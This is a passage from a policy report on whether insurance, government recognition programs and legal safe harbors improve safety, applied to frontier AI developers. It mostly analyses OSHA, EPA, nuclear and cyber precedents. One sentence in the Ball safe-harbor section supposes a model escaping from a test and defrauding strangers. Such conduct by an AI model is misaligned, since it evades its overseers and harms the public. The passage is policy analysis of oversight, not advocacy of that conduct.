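The American nuclear industry has a much closer relationship with its insurers. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators of large reactors must carry liability insurance. Each site now has $500 million of coverage from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $166 million for each reactor it owns, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The Act caps the industry's liability at that total and leaves Congress to decide how to pay for any damage beyond it.

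An operator with two reactors could therefore owe $332 million for another company's accident. This gives operators a reason to care about one another's safety, as Friedman's proposal would do for AI developers. The insurance pool also sends its engineers to inspect plants and recommend improvements. In a short essay, aashishreddy argues that these incentives adapted faster than regulation could, but offers no accident data.

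A second insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), is a mutual owned by the power companies. It covers damage to the plants themselves and the cost of long shutdowns. NEIL requires its members to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced nuclear staff to grade each plant, something an ordinary insurer would struggle to do itself. NEIL considers these grades when it sets premiums, so a plant that its peers judge to be poorly run can cost more to insure.

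After INPO began its work, American reactors became more reliable and had far fewer emergency shutdowns. It is hard to say how much insurance contributed, because the federal regulator also tightened its rules after the Three Mile Island accident and kept its own inspectors at every plant. Operators also had strong reasons to avoid accidents even with insurance. The cleanup at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, of which property insurance paid $300 million. Compared with such losses, a premium discount may have been a small part of an operator's incentive.

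### What cyber insurers failed to learn

Insurers have sold cover for data breaches and hacking since the late 1990s. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that these insurers largely failed to improve computer security as much as many people expected, because they learned little about which security measures prevent losses. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to face similar problems.

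One problem was that cyber insurers relied heavily on questionnaires. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued an Illinois electronics company, International Control Services, after a ransomware attack. The company had stated in its application that it used multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Travelers alleged that the company used it only to protect its firewall, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy. Travelers avoided paying, but it learned of the missing safeguard only after the attack.

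Insurers also learned less from breaches than they could have. Companies usually put lawyers in charge of investigating a breach so that the findings would stay confidential if customers sued. In earlier interviews, Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods found that these lawyers often told investigators not to write a full report, or kept the report from the insurer. Liability is supposed to give insurers a reason to study accidents, but companies' fear of it kept insurers from getting the evidence they needed to do so.

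Competition made it harder for insurers to be strict, since a customer that disliked one insurer's demands could go to a rival with a shorter questionnaire. When ransomware losses surged around 2020, insurers became stricter for a while. They raised prices sharply, and many refused to cover companies without multifactor authentication. This requirement was probably useful, but security experts had been recommending multifactor authentication for years, so it is better evidence that insurers can spread a known precaution than that they can discover a new one.

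### Why the results differ

Trout separates two questions about any insurance market. The first is how far firms fall short of the right level of care before they buy insurance, which determines how much an insurer could improve their care. The second is whether the insurer can do enough to outweigh the moral hazard it creates. He argues that the answer to the second depends on the type of policyholder, risk and insurer, and on the structure of the market.

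| Risk | What insurers could observe | Who sold the cover | Apparent effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel tanks | Tank age, material and past leaks | Several competing companies | Fewer leaks than under a flat-rate fund |
| Workplace injuries | Mostly past claims | Companies or public boards | Probably some reduction, partly obscured by claims management |
| Car accidents | Age and driving record, but not daily driving | Many competing companies | Possibly more deaths |
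| Nuclear accidents | Inspections and peer grades | A pool and a mutual | Probably safer, but hard to separate from regulation |
| Hacking | Mostly questionnaires | Many competing companies | Little demonstrated improvement |

Market structure matters most when insurers must pay to find out which safety measures work. Suppose research costing $3 million would save the market $4 million in claims. A single insurer for the industry would fund it. One of four equal competitors would save only $1 million, so it would leave the research to its rivals. This supports Trout's preference for a single insurer, ideally the mutual described earlier.

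*The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, 2022) is more skeptical of insurers in general. Trout cites it for examples of insurers that failed to coordinate, underpriced risk to win customers, and even encouraged policyholders to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. A mutual with no competitors would largely solve the first two problems but not the third, because developers would still want to keep damaging evidence out of court. A mutual might also be too lenient, since the companies it inspects own it.

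The fuel tank study complicates both positions. Leaks fell in Michigan even though insurers there competed, so Trout's single insurer is not always necessary. But engineers already knew how to prevent leaks, so the insurers only had to identify the bad tanks and charge more for them.

Frontier AI is much less well understood than nuclear reactors. Nuclear insurers also had few disasters to learn from, but reactor designs changed slowly and physics limited how they could fail, as aashishreddy points out. AI models change within months. A mutual would have more reason than competing insurers to study them, but in its first years it would price catastrophic risk mostly by expert judgment.

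### What AI insurance covers in 2026

Most businesses insure against AI failures through policies that don't mention AI. Trout reported in 2025 that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover the kinds of harm seen so far, such as false statements by chatbots and copyright violations. Courts also tend to side with the policyholder when the wording is ambiguous. But an insurer that covers AI unintentionally has probably not priced the risk, so a developer gets no discount for a safer model.

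Insurers have started to remove this accidental cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Exclusions could help safety if firms then buy separate AI policies with risk-rated prices, but if firms go without AI cover, no insurer will have a reason to inspect them.

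Some insurers do sell specialist AI policies. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla began selling AI liability cover through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, audits AI agents against its own standard, AIUC-1, and ties cover to the result. Such a standard gives insurers a list of precautions to check, much as tank insurers checked age and material. Specialist policies typically have limits in the tens of millions of dollars at most and mainly suit businesses that sell or use AI products. The loss record is still too short to tell whether firms that meet the standard have fewer accidents.

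Frontier developers disclose little about their own insurance. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although one of its sources said the figure was much lower. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle legal claims. In September 2025, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors, five times the $300 million reported for OpenAI's cover. Developers may have bought more cover since then.

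Even the higher figure is far too small to cover a catastrophe. It is 15 percent of the $2 billion minimum that Trout wants the law to require, and 1.5 percent of the $20 billion he considers the most any company could buy. Much of that coverage might not apply anyway. Besides the exclusions for nuclear harm and infrastructure failure, Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, and they also limit the payment for any one error. Under a policy with a $5 million limit per claim, for example, the insurer would pay $5 million in total for a data breach that led to 50 lawsuits.

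Even if insurers were more willing to offer coverage, they could not fully cover the largest losses. Trout estimates that about $1.1 trillion in capital backs all property and casualty insurance in the United States, so a single $1 trillion disaster would consume nearly all of it.

Current policies could create only a correspondingly small incentive. Insurers quoted Trout 6 to 10 percent a year for catastrophe cover, so a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. A developer that earned a 25 percent discount would save $4.5 million to $7.5 million. That could pay for a thorough annual audit, but it is only about 1 percent of the $500 million that a month's delay to a major release cost in the earlier example.

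## Whether recognition programs improve performance or reward firms that were already good

Official recognition costs a government far less than a tax credit. An agency can put a company on a public list, let it use a logo, or inspect it less often, and the company gets something to show its customers and staff. Two American agencies have run large recognition programs, one for workplace safety and one for pollution. Both said their members were the best performers in their industries, but even where that was true, the programs may not have caused it.

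### Better members, same behavior

Suppose an industry has 100 factories of equal size. Twenty careful ones have 2 injuries a year per 100 workers and the other 80 have 4.5, so the average is 4. The government starts a program for safe factories, and the careful 20 join. The members' injury rate is half the industry average, even though no factory has changed anything. Because of this selection problem, a gap between members and nonmembers is weak evidence of additionality (improvement caused by the program).

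Luck can produce the same illusion at small sites. A factory with 50 workers in this industry would average 2 injuries a year. Even with only average safety, it has a 41 percent chance of having one injury or none in a given year, which would put its rate at half the industry average or lower. Over three years, the chance of a rate that low is 15 percent. A program that admits factories after one good year will therefore enroll many factories that were only lucky.

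Comparing how much members and nonmembers improve is better than comparing their levels of performance, but it can still mislead. The EPA's 33/50 program, launched in 1991, asked companies to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. Participants cut those releases by 49 percent between 1991 and 1994, and nonparticipants by 30 percent. As Coglianese and Nash (2008) point out in *Government Clubs*, whatever led companies to sign up may also have led them to cut pollution. Studies that tried to correct for this reached different conclusions. Khanna and Damon linked the program to a 28 percent decline in the chemical industry's releases. Gamper-Rabindran left out two chemicals that an international treaty was already phasing out, and found that the program had not reduced emissions in most industries.

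The cleanest test would be to admit qualified applicants by lottery and compare the winners with the losers, but neither agency did this.

### Strict entry or a large membership

Recognition is informative only if the agency turns firms away. Suppose 20 of 100 firms are careful. A strict program admits 16 of the careful firms and 2 careless ones, so a customer who sees the label can be 89 percent confident that the firm is careful. A looser program admits all 20 careful firms and 60 careless ones. Its label raises the customer's confidence from 20 percent to only 25 percent.

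But strict entry requirements keep membership small. A company could join 33/50 by sending the EPA a one-paragraph letter, and about 1,300 did. Project XL, which the EPA started in 1995, offered a much larger reward: the agency would waive almost any of its rules for a company that could show it would pollute less without the rule. Negotiating an agreement took 26 months on average, and early applicants spent about $350,000 per proposal. Only about 50 organizations completed an agreement.

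In *Performance Track's Postmortem*, Coglianese and Nash (2014) report that the participation paradox mentioned earlier held across 29 EPA programs. SunWise, which sent information about sun protection to anyone who filled in a form, had about 13,000 members. Sustainable Futures, which required days of training in return for lighter testing requirements on new chemicals, had 8. This comparison proves little because the two programs had such different audiences. Tiers within a single state program are more comparable. Wisconsin's program had 82 members in its easiest tier and 6 in its hardest, although fewer firms could have qualified for the hardest tier.

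Coglianese and Nash attribute the pattern to politics. An agency that gives a company lighter supervision has to defend that choice to Congress and environmental groups, so it demands more proof before offering a larger reward. The extra demands deter more firms than the reward attracts.

An agency can escape this trade-off for a while by relaxing its standards, particularly if it judges the program by its size.

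### OSHA's model workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the United States, started its Voluntary Protection Programs in 1982. To join, a workplace needs injury and illness rates below its industry's average, no open enforcement action, and no willful violations in the previous three years. It also needs a safety system that covers management and worker involvement, hazard analysis, hazard control, and training. Three to five reviewers typically spend about four days on site before OSHA admits a workplace.

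In return, OSHA recognizes the workplace as exemplary and exempts it from routine inspections. Inspectors still come after a death, a serious injury or a worker's complaint. Members in the top tier, called Star, undergo a full review only every three to five years.

OSHA officials said the best measure of the program's success was that members' injury rates were about 50 percent below their industries' averages. Some of that gap follows automatically from the entry rule, which admits only workplaces with below-average rates.

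GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) examined how OSHA policed its members. Between January 2003 and August 2008, 32 workers died at 30 member sites. OSHA's regional offices were supposed to review each site's safety system after a death and decide whether it should stay in the program, but the program's files contained no record that they had done so. From interviews and inspection files, GAO pieced together what had happened to the 30 sites:

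| Outcome | Sites |
|---|---|
| Stayed in the program until the next scheduled review | 17 |
| Received one-year conditional status | 5 |
| Withdrew voluntarily | 5 |
| Still under investigation | 3 |

One site that stayed in the program had three fatal accidents. Another received ten citations connected with a death, seven of them for serious violations, and kept its Star status.

The 32 deaths are not evidence that members were unusually dangerous. Members employed roughly 500,000 people at the start of the period and 885,000 at the end, so their death rate was about one per 100,000 workers a year or slightly lower. The national rate was about four, though that includes very dangerous jobs such as fishing and logging. OSHA's response is more worrying, because workers and customers can learn little from a label that a member can keep after seven serious violations.

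GAO also found that the injury rates were unreliable. Among the sampled sites with enough data to check, 35 percent had reported rates to OSHA that differed from those OSHA's reviewers noted on site. One had reported zero when the true rate was 1.7. Some employees said managers used the program's injury limits to pressure workers not to report injuries, a problem unions also feared under Ontario's insurance rebates. Even on the reported figures, 12 percent of members had a three-year injury or illness rate above their industry's average.

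Meanwhile, OSHA was trying to expand the program. It gave regional offices yearly targets for new members, and membership grew from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008. It also enrolled seven of its own offices. In 2008 it made the injury test easier by letting sites qualify on their most recent year instead of a three-year average. By then, 39 percent of members had 100 workers or fewer, so one lucky year could affect whether many of them qualified.

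OSHA had never compared members with similar workplaces outside the program. It hired the polling company Gallup to study the program's effect, but GAO judged the results unreliable. Only 34 percent of members completed the questionnaire, and nobody verified their answers.

OSHA then tightened its procedures. GAO reports that the agency began auditing regional files every year and required reviewers to reconcile the injury figures members reported with those found on site. GAO closed all three of its recommendations as implemented. But in December 2013 the Labor Department's inspector general reported that OSHA still lacked reliable data on its members, and that about 13 percent of them had above-average injury rates or citations for safety violations.

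OSHA rarely expels sites from the program. By early 2013 it had asked only 22 to leave, according to Coglianese and Nash, while 979 had left voluntarily, some perhaps to avoid expulsion. The program had 2,339 sites in October 2013 and has continued since, although Congress has never written it into law. In 2023, OSHA asked for public comment on how to modernize it.

### Who joined Performance Track

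The EPA modeled Performance Track on OSHA's program and ran it from 2000 to 2009. An applicant needed a formal system for managing its environmental effects, a clean legal record, past improvements in at least two areas, and commitments to improve in four more. It also had to show that it kept its local community informed. The EPA largely let the applicant choose the size of its commitments.

Members of Performance Track could fly its flag, use its logo and meet senior officials. They became a low priority for routine inspections, could store hazardous waste longer, and could file some pollution reports less often. The EPA estimated that the lighter rules would save the average member only about $1,350 a year. In a 2006 survey, members ranked those benefits last among twelve possible reasons for joining.

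Of 1,044 applicants, the EPA admitted 783. The other 261 withdrew or were refused, and where the EPA recorded a reason, it was most often compliance problems. The EPA later removed or declined to renew 82 members, and another 154 chose to leave, so 547 remained at the end.

EPA staff did not visit applicants before admitting them, and visited fewer than a third of members over the program's life. In 2003 they found substandard management systems at 15 of the 24 facilities they visited. The EPA then required outside certification of those systems, and the problems became less common. This is some of the better evidence from the program that a stricter test made a difference, though it concerns management systems, not pollution.

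The evidence on pollution is mixed. The EPA's inspector general found that 22 of 27 members had lower toxic releases than their sector's average, and 22 of 35 had better compliance records. But a facility can be better than average without being a leader. A separate analysis ranked 129 members by the health risk from their releases, and 64 percent were in the riskier half of all facilities that had to report. The ranking did not adjust for size, so a large chemical plant could have ranked as high-risk even if it was well run.

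Coglianese and Nash matched five members with five similar facilities that had never applied, to find out what set members apart. All ten had clean compliance records, and nine had reduced their toxic releases. The members differed mainly in their attitude to outsiders. Their managers had strong support from their bosses for joining voluntary programs and described membership as "advertising". Managers at the other facilities cared more about customers than about impressing regulators or community groups, and saw such programs as a distraction.

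Five pairs are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the results of a survey with 678 responses were in the same direction. Most of the answers below are scores on a five-point scale.

| | Applicants to Performance Track | Other facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of recognition as a top performer | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| How often they sought community or environmental groups' opinions | 3.1 | 2.3 |
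| Importance of exemption from inspections | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Rating of their own environmental performance | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Areas in which they said they exceeded the law (out of nine) | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Active in another voluntary program | 75% | 31% |

Applicants claimed to do more than the law required. But these were their own assessments, and firms that value recognition, which Coglianese and Nash call "extroverts", may also describe themselves more favorably. Community outreach was one of the four entry requirements, so the EPA was partly selecting for extroverts.

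In *Promoting Self-Governance via Public Recognition*, Coglianese and Nash report that their evidence on OSHA's program reinforces these findings.

### What the programs' defenders say

The EPA's inspector general found that only 2 of 30 members met all their commitments. The EPA disputed the inspector general's methods and some of the data, and replied that many of the commitments were deliberately ambitious and that members had met more than half of their commitments overall. This reply is reasonable, because members would have chosen easier targets if the EPA had punished every missed one. However, it does not show that members improved more than they would have outside the program.

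Daniel Fiorino, who managed Performance Track at the EPA, thought such programs could change the regulatory system as a whole. Hassell, Clancy and colleagues were more cautious in *An Assessment of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's National Environmental Performance Track* (2010), written for the research organization RAND. They judged that the program's concept, design and implementation had "mixed success", but wanted the EPA to keep experimenting with voluntary programs, with a tighter focus, clearer expectations and independent evaluation. By then the EPA had closed Performance Track. Lisa Jackson, the agency's new head, had called the program "window-dressing" shortly before she was nominated.

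Defenders can also point to benefits that don't show up in average injury and pollution figures. Workers at one site in OSHA's program told GAO that joining had resolved safety problems they had raised for years.

A stronger defense is that a program can do good just by sorting firms correctly. Suppose one routine inspection prevents 0.1 injuries at a careful factory and 0.5 at an ordinary one. If inspectors skip 20 careful factories and visit 20 more ordinary ones, they prevent 8 additional injuries, even though the careful factories haven't changed. On this view, rewarding firms that were already good is the purpose of the program. But the sorting has to be accurate and take less staff time than the inspections it saves. OSHA's four-day entry review alone takes 12 to 20 person-days.

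### The Baldrige award's 820 to 1

Arbel's proposed presidential medal for AI safety is modeled on the Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, which Congress created in 1987 to encourage better management. Applicants describe how they run their organizations, and trained volunteers assess them against published criteria. Even applicants that don't win receive a detailed report on their strengths and weaknesses. The government limits the number of winners.

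The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that runs the award, often cites a benefit-to-cost ratio of 820 to 1 for the program. The figure comes from a 2011 study of 273 organizations that had applied since 2006, which the agency commissioned from the economists Albert Link and John Scott. Link and Scott asked applicants what they had gained and what the same gains would have cost without the program. They added estimates of the value to customers and to the wider economy, then divided the total by the program's cost.

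The ratio therefore depends on applicants' guesses about what would have happened without the award. Organizations that have spent months on an application have some reason to think it was worthwhile, and well-managed ones might have improved anyway with a consultant or a textbook. York and Miree (2004) found that winners of quality awards tended to have better financial results than other companies both before and after winning, as would be expected if the awards selected companies that were already doing well.

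However, the 820 to 1 ratio is so large that the program would be worthwhile even if the estimate were far too high. If the award caused only 1 percent of the claimed benefits, the ratio would be about 8 to 1, and the program would break even at roughly 0.12 percent. The study makes it plausible that a cheap program with useful feedback pays for itself, but 820 to 1 should not be taken as a measured effect.

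The award's scarcity would also be hard to reproduce in AI. If the president gave three medals a year and only ten frontier developers competed, the average developer would win about every three years. A developer could also win for being the best of the ten even if none of them was safe enough.

### What an AI program could offer its members

OSHA and the EPA mostly offered praise and lighter supervision. A government-backed AI safety program could offer help that developers can't easily buy.

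One example is testing that relies on classified information. A company cannot lawfully assemble the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a model's answers would help someone build a nuclear weapon. In 2025, Anthropic said it had worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a filter that detects dangerous conversations about nuclear technology.

Government testers can also find ordinary security flaws. OpenAI reported in 2025 that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker could have combined them to take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Finding such flaws improves safety directly, even if the developer joined only for publicity, so the case for the program depends less on whether membership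 changed anyone's attitude.

Members could also receive warnings about attempts to steal models, reports of new ways to defeat safeguards, and a say in technical standards. These benefits reward membership only if nonmembers go without them, but unlike withholding a medal, withholding a warning about an attack also puts the public at risk. If foreign hackers are stealing models by a particular method, the government should warn all ten developers, including the one that refused to join.

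The government could sensibly share urgent warnings with every developer and reserve expensive help for members. It would tell nonmembers when an attack was under way, but only members would get a team of specialists to test their defenses. Membership would be less rewarding than if the government withheld everything from nonmembers, but a developer's refusal to join would not expose the public to a theft that a warning could have prevented.

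### An entry test for careful developers

Performance Track's application was 29 pages long, and the EPA and its contractor coached applicants through it. A frontier developer with a capable policy team could complete something similar in a few weeks. To separate careful developers from those that are merely good at public relations, passing the test has to cost the careless ones more:

cost of passing for a careful developer < value of membership < cost of passing for a careless one

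Suppose membership is worth $20 million a year. A careful developer already does most of what the test requires and would have to spend only $8 million to pass, while a careless one would have to spend $60 million, so only the careful developer joins. But if the careless developer can produce convincing paperwork for $3 million, it joins too, and the label no longer distinguishes between them.

In the version that works, the program recognizes the careful developer but doesn't change the careless one. To change it, the government would have to make membership more valuable. If membership were worth $70 million, the careless developer would join too, and if it could not fake the test, it would have to spend the $60 million to become careful. So a program that improves safety should attract some members that were not good to begin with. If the test were easy to fake, a larger reward would only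 lead careless developers to produce the paperwork needed to pass.

Published principles, conference appearances and community outreach should therefore earn firms no credit. The compute records, surprise inspections and staff interviews discussed earlier would be harder to fake, if reviewers choose whom to interview.

Reviewers could also ask for past cases where a safety finding delayed or changed a release, with the internal messages from the time. These cases are especially useful because they show what the developer gave up. But relying on them could be unfair to a developer whose models had never failed a serious test, and a company that knew the criteria might stage a short delay. Reviewers would need to judge whether the reason for a delay was real and how much the developer lost by it.

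With only ten developers to review, a strict test would be more practical than it was for the EPA. A review 100 times as long as OSHA's would take 1,200 to 2,000 person-days per developer. Reviewing all ten every year would require roughly 55 to 90 full-time staff, while the EPA assigned 365 to its voluntary programs in 2006. Finding people with the right skills would be harder than paying them.

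The program would also need a credible way to remove members. With only ten developers, expelling one would make headlines and might embarrass the officials who had admitted it, so they would be tempted to overlook problems, as OSHA's regional offices seem to have done. Automatic suspension after a serious incident, pending a review, would mean officials didn't have to make the first decision. But if every reported incident led to suspension, developers would report fewer of them. A better rule would suspend a member automatically for concealing an incident, and for a reported one only if reviewers found that the member had ignored a known danger.

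Ten developers are too few for the statistical comparisons that OSHA and the EPA could have made but did not. The government could still record each developer's practices before the program begins and repeat the same tests on members and nonmembers afterward. It could also phase in the testing help, choosing at random which five developers receive it in the first year. This approach could not detect a small effect, but if the first five fixed many more flaws than the other five, officials would have better evidence than OSHA had gathered after 27 years.

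## Whether legal protection and faster approval raise or lower care

Protection from lawsuits, fines or slow reviews could be worth far more to a developer than a medal. The usual form is a safe harbor, a rule that limits legal liability for those who meet stated conditions. A regulator can offer a similar exchange by waiving rules or speeding up an approval. Either way, the state reduces liability or oversight in return for a safety practice. Care rises only if that practice makes the developer more careful than the removed liability or oversight would have.

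### What the state gets for giving up liability

In the earlier liability example, $4 million of testing cut the chance of a $200 million harm from 5 percent to 2 percent, and another $3 million of testing cut it to 1 percent. A developer liable for all the harm bought only the first round, so its total cost was $8 million, half for testing and half in expected damages.

Suppose the state now offers complete protection from damages to any developer that follows a stated practice.

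| Required practice | Cost to the developer | Does it accept? | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A checklist that leaves the chance at 4% | $1 million | Yes | Rises from 2% to 4% |
| Both rounds of testing | $7 million | Yes | Falls from 2% to 1% |
| Both rounds and $2 million of further work | $9 million | No | Stays at 2% |

The checklist doubles the risk, because the developer drops its testing once it no longer has to pay damages. The strictest practice has no effect, because it costs more than the $8 million the developer already expects to spend. Only the middle practice raises care, and it still leaves injured people with $2 million of expected harm and no compensation. The second round also costs more than the harm it prevents, so a safe harbor adds little where liability already works well.

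Safe harbors are more useful where liability gives developers too little reason to take care. If only one victim in four could win a case, the developer would expect to pay $2.5 million without any testing. Testing would save it $1.5 million, less than the testing would cost, so it would not test. The checklist that lowered care before would now raise it, because the developer would otherwise do no testing.

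However, weak liability also makes protection less valuable. In this case the developer would accept a practice costing up to $2.5 million in exchange for protection, which is too little for the $4 million round of testing that prevents $6 million of harm. The same problem arises with catastrophes. The judgment-proof firm in the earlier example expected to pay only $0.5 billion in damages, so protection from them could not induce it to spend $2 billion on safety. A developer that fears an unpredictable verdict might pay somewhat more than its expected damages to avoid one.

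### How strong the protection is

Legislators can make the protection weaker than full immunity. In the table below, a developer expects to owe $4 million in damages and could prevent another $2 million of expected harm. An affirmative defense is assumed to remove 90 percent of its damages, a presumption 50 percent, and evidence of an audit 10 percent.

| Design | What happens in court | Value to the developer | What it still saves by preventing the $2 million of harm |
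|---|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | The claim fails unless an exception applies | $4 million | Nothing |
| Affirmative defense | The developer wins if it proves it met the conditions | $3.6 million | $0.2 million |
| Presumption of reasonable care | The court assumes the developer was careful until the injured person's evidence shows otherwise | $2 million | $1 million |
| Evidence a court may weigh | The audit is one fact among many | $0.4 million | $1.8 million |

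Stronger legal protection attracts more developers but gives them less reason to do anything the certificate doesn't require. The exceptions to the protection matter more than its legal label. For example, an affirmative defense is close to immunity if a developer can prove it by producing a certificate.

### Ball's opt-in certification

The most developed proposal for AI, near the top of that table, is *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). Dean Ball wrote it while he was a fellow at Fathom, an organization that promotes private AI oversight, and at two think tanks. Under his proposal, a government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers every year. Developers could choose whether to take part. Those that earned a certificate could not be sued in tort, the branch of law that compensates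 people for injuries, when a customer misused their models to harm someone.

Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose owner does not have to compensate the victims of fraud committed by phone. He also thinks judges and juries with no expertise would set poor standards, one lawsuit at a time. He cites estimates that victims receive only about half of the money paid out in tort cases, compared with 85 percent under the federal program for people injured by vaccines. But that program pays victims from a fund, and Ball's proposal has none, so someone harmed through misuse could only pursue the person who misused the model.

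Ball's safe harbor has substantial exclusions. A developer would lose protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would also remain liable under statutes such as consumer protection law, and for harm from its own use of its models, such as when a model escapes from a test and defrauds strangers. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks carried out by agents OpenAI had made. The safe harbor would not cover such attacks if the developer was running the agents itself.

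Competing certifiers have a reason to be lenient. To counter this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's license, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. A careful developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a lax certifier. If protection is worth $100 million and a lax certifier has a 2 percent chance of losing its license, the careful developer would pay up to $2 million more for a stricter one.

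That depends on the commission being willing to act. With ten developers and only a few qualified certifiers, revoking one certifier's license could expose half the industry to lawsuits at once. Ball calls the power a "blunt instrument" and wants the commission to use it only after serious misconduct, which would leave moderately lax certifiers at little risk of losing their licenses.

He also describes weaker versions of the safe harbor. It could cover only harms below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. Above that, developers would get either a presumption of reasonable care or no protection. This would preserve more of the incentive to prevent disasters, but it would also remove the smaller lawsuits that Weil wants to use to charge developers for near misses. Another version would replace immunity with a presumption of reasonable care in every case, though Ball expects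 some developers would then decline to join.

### Disclosure in Congress, testing in Texas

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in June 2025, would give developers legal protection when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products to serve clients. A developer would have to publish a description of its model and the instructions that govern the model's behavior. It would also have to tell professionals about known limitations and update these documents promptly. The protection would not cover reckless or willful misconduct.

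The bill would require little that is new, because most large developers already publish something similar. Professionals would remain liable for malpractice, which gives them a reason to choose tools carefully. But developers would have less reason to retrain a faulty model, and a doctor cannot retrain it for them.

Texas offers narrower protection under an AI law that took effect in January 2026. The law bans a short list of intentional abuses, such as building a system to encourage self-harm, and only the attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defense if it discovers its own violation through testing, or through an internal review while substantially following a recognized risk framework, such as the one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

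Protecting companies that find their own violations is sensible because it removes one reason not to look. But the defense is unlikely to change much at a frontier developer. It applies only to penalties under the Texas law, which are at most $200,000 for a violation the company can't correct, and it doesn't stop an injured person from suing under ordinary tort law.

### How California's safe harbor shrank

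California's SB 813 initially offered much stronger legal protection, but its final version offered almost none. Fathom sponsored the bill and hoped to become one of its certifiers. The March 2025 version gave an affirmative defense to anyone sued over injury or property damage caused by a certified AI product, unless their misconduct was intentional. This was broader than Ball's proposal because it covered more than misuse and also protected reckless companies.

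The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, called its legal protection "near total immunity". It gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in a certified self-driving system, deploys it anyway and kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the developer. Companies would also have a reason not to investigate certified products, because faults they didn't know about could not be used to prove intent. In the committee's view, companies would take no more care than certification required, and competition among certifiers would keep lowering that requirement.

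The bill's author agreed to replace the defense with a presumption of reasonable care that covered only developers. A committee then held back that version in May 2025, according to BillTrack50. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a 2026 version that called for two levels of audit, a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard".

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a weaker version on September 9, 2026. Under the final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state will designate expert auditors called independent verification organizations, but developers don't have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system was audited to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

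Courts could probably consider such an audit already. Consumer Attorneys of California, which opposed the original bill, told the Senate committee that companies can argue in any negligence case that they followed good standards. According to Mondaq's legal summary, the clause's exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An injured person might also use an audit, for instance to show that auditors had warned the developer about a fault.

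If an audit reduced expected damages by a tenth, a developer would need to expect at least $10 million of damages to justify a $1 million audit on legal grounds alone. A large developer could easily expect that much, but a small one might not. The software industry group BSA warned that customers and courts might come to treat a state-designated auditor as necessary even where other checks would work better.

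A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may check whether companies' AI controls meet California law. They may not review their own earlier work or have interests that would impair their objectivity.

### From voluntary audits to proposed mandates

On September 18, nine days after signing SB 813, Newsom issued executive order N-9-26, which moved the deadline for the rules on designating auditors from January 1, 2028, to May 1, 2027. The order also called for recommendations by November 16 on placing auditors inside frontier developers and creating a "kill switch" for dangerous models.

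The report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* recommends dropping the voluntary approach. The state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors.

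Auditors would need licenses, and the state might assign them to developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Officials could order the immediate shutdown of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic threat, subject to later court review. UA.News notes that none of this is binding without legislation. Legislators could introduce bills starting December 7.

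If California adopts these recommendations, it will no longer need to offer frontier developers legal protection to persuade them to accept an audit. It could still reward developers for exceeding the baseline, but the report emphasizes requirements.

### What earlier safe harbors achieved

Ohio has offered a safe harbor for cybersecurity since 2018. A company that loses customers' data has an affirmative defense against claims that its security was inadequate, provided it had a written program that reasonably conformed to a recognized standard. The requirements depend on the company's size and resources. Several states have copied the idea, though Connecticut's version blocks only punitive damages.

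There is little evidence on whether companies in these states have suffered fewer breaches. A comparison would be difficult because many companies operate nationwide and already follow the same standards to satisfy customers or federal regulators. The defense tends to matter most after a breach, when the two sides argue about whether the company really followed its program, so a company can't be sure in advance that it will be protected. This uncertainty weakens the incentive, but it also makes a program that exists only on paper less useful.

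The SAFETY Act of 2002 offers stronger protection to sellers of anti-terrorism technology. After September 11, 2001, Congress feared that companies would not sell products such as bomb detectors if one failure could bankrupt them. The Department of Homeland Security reviews each product and decides how much insurance the seller must carry. If the product fails in a terrorist attack, the seller owes at most that amount and no punitive damages. Products that pass a further review get a presumption that defeats most claims unless the seller misled the department.

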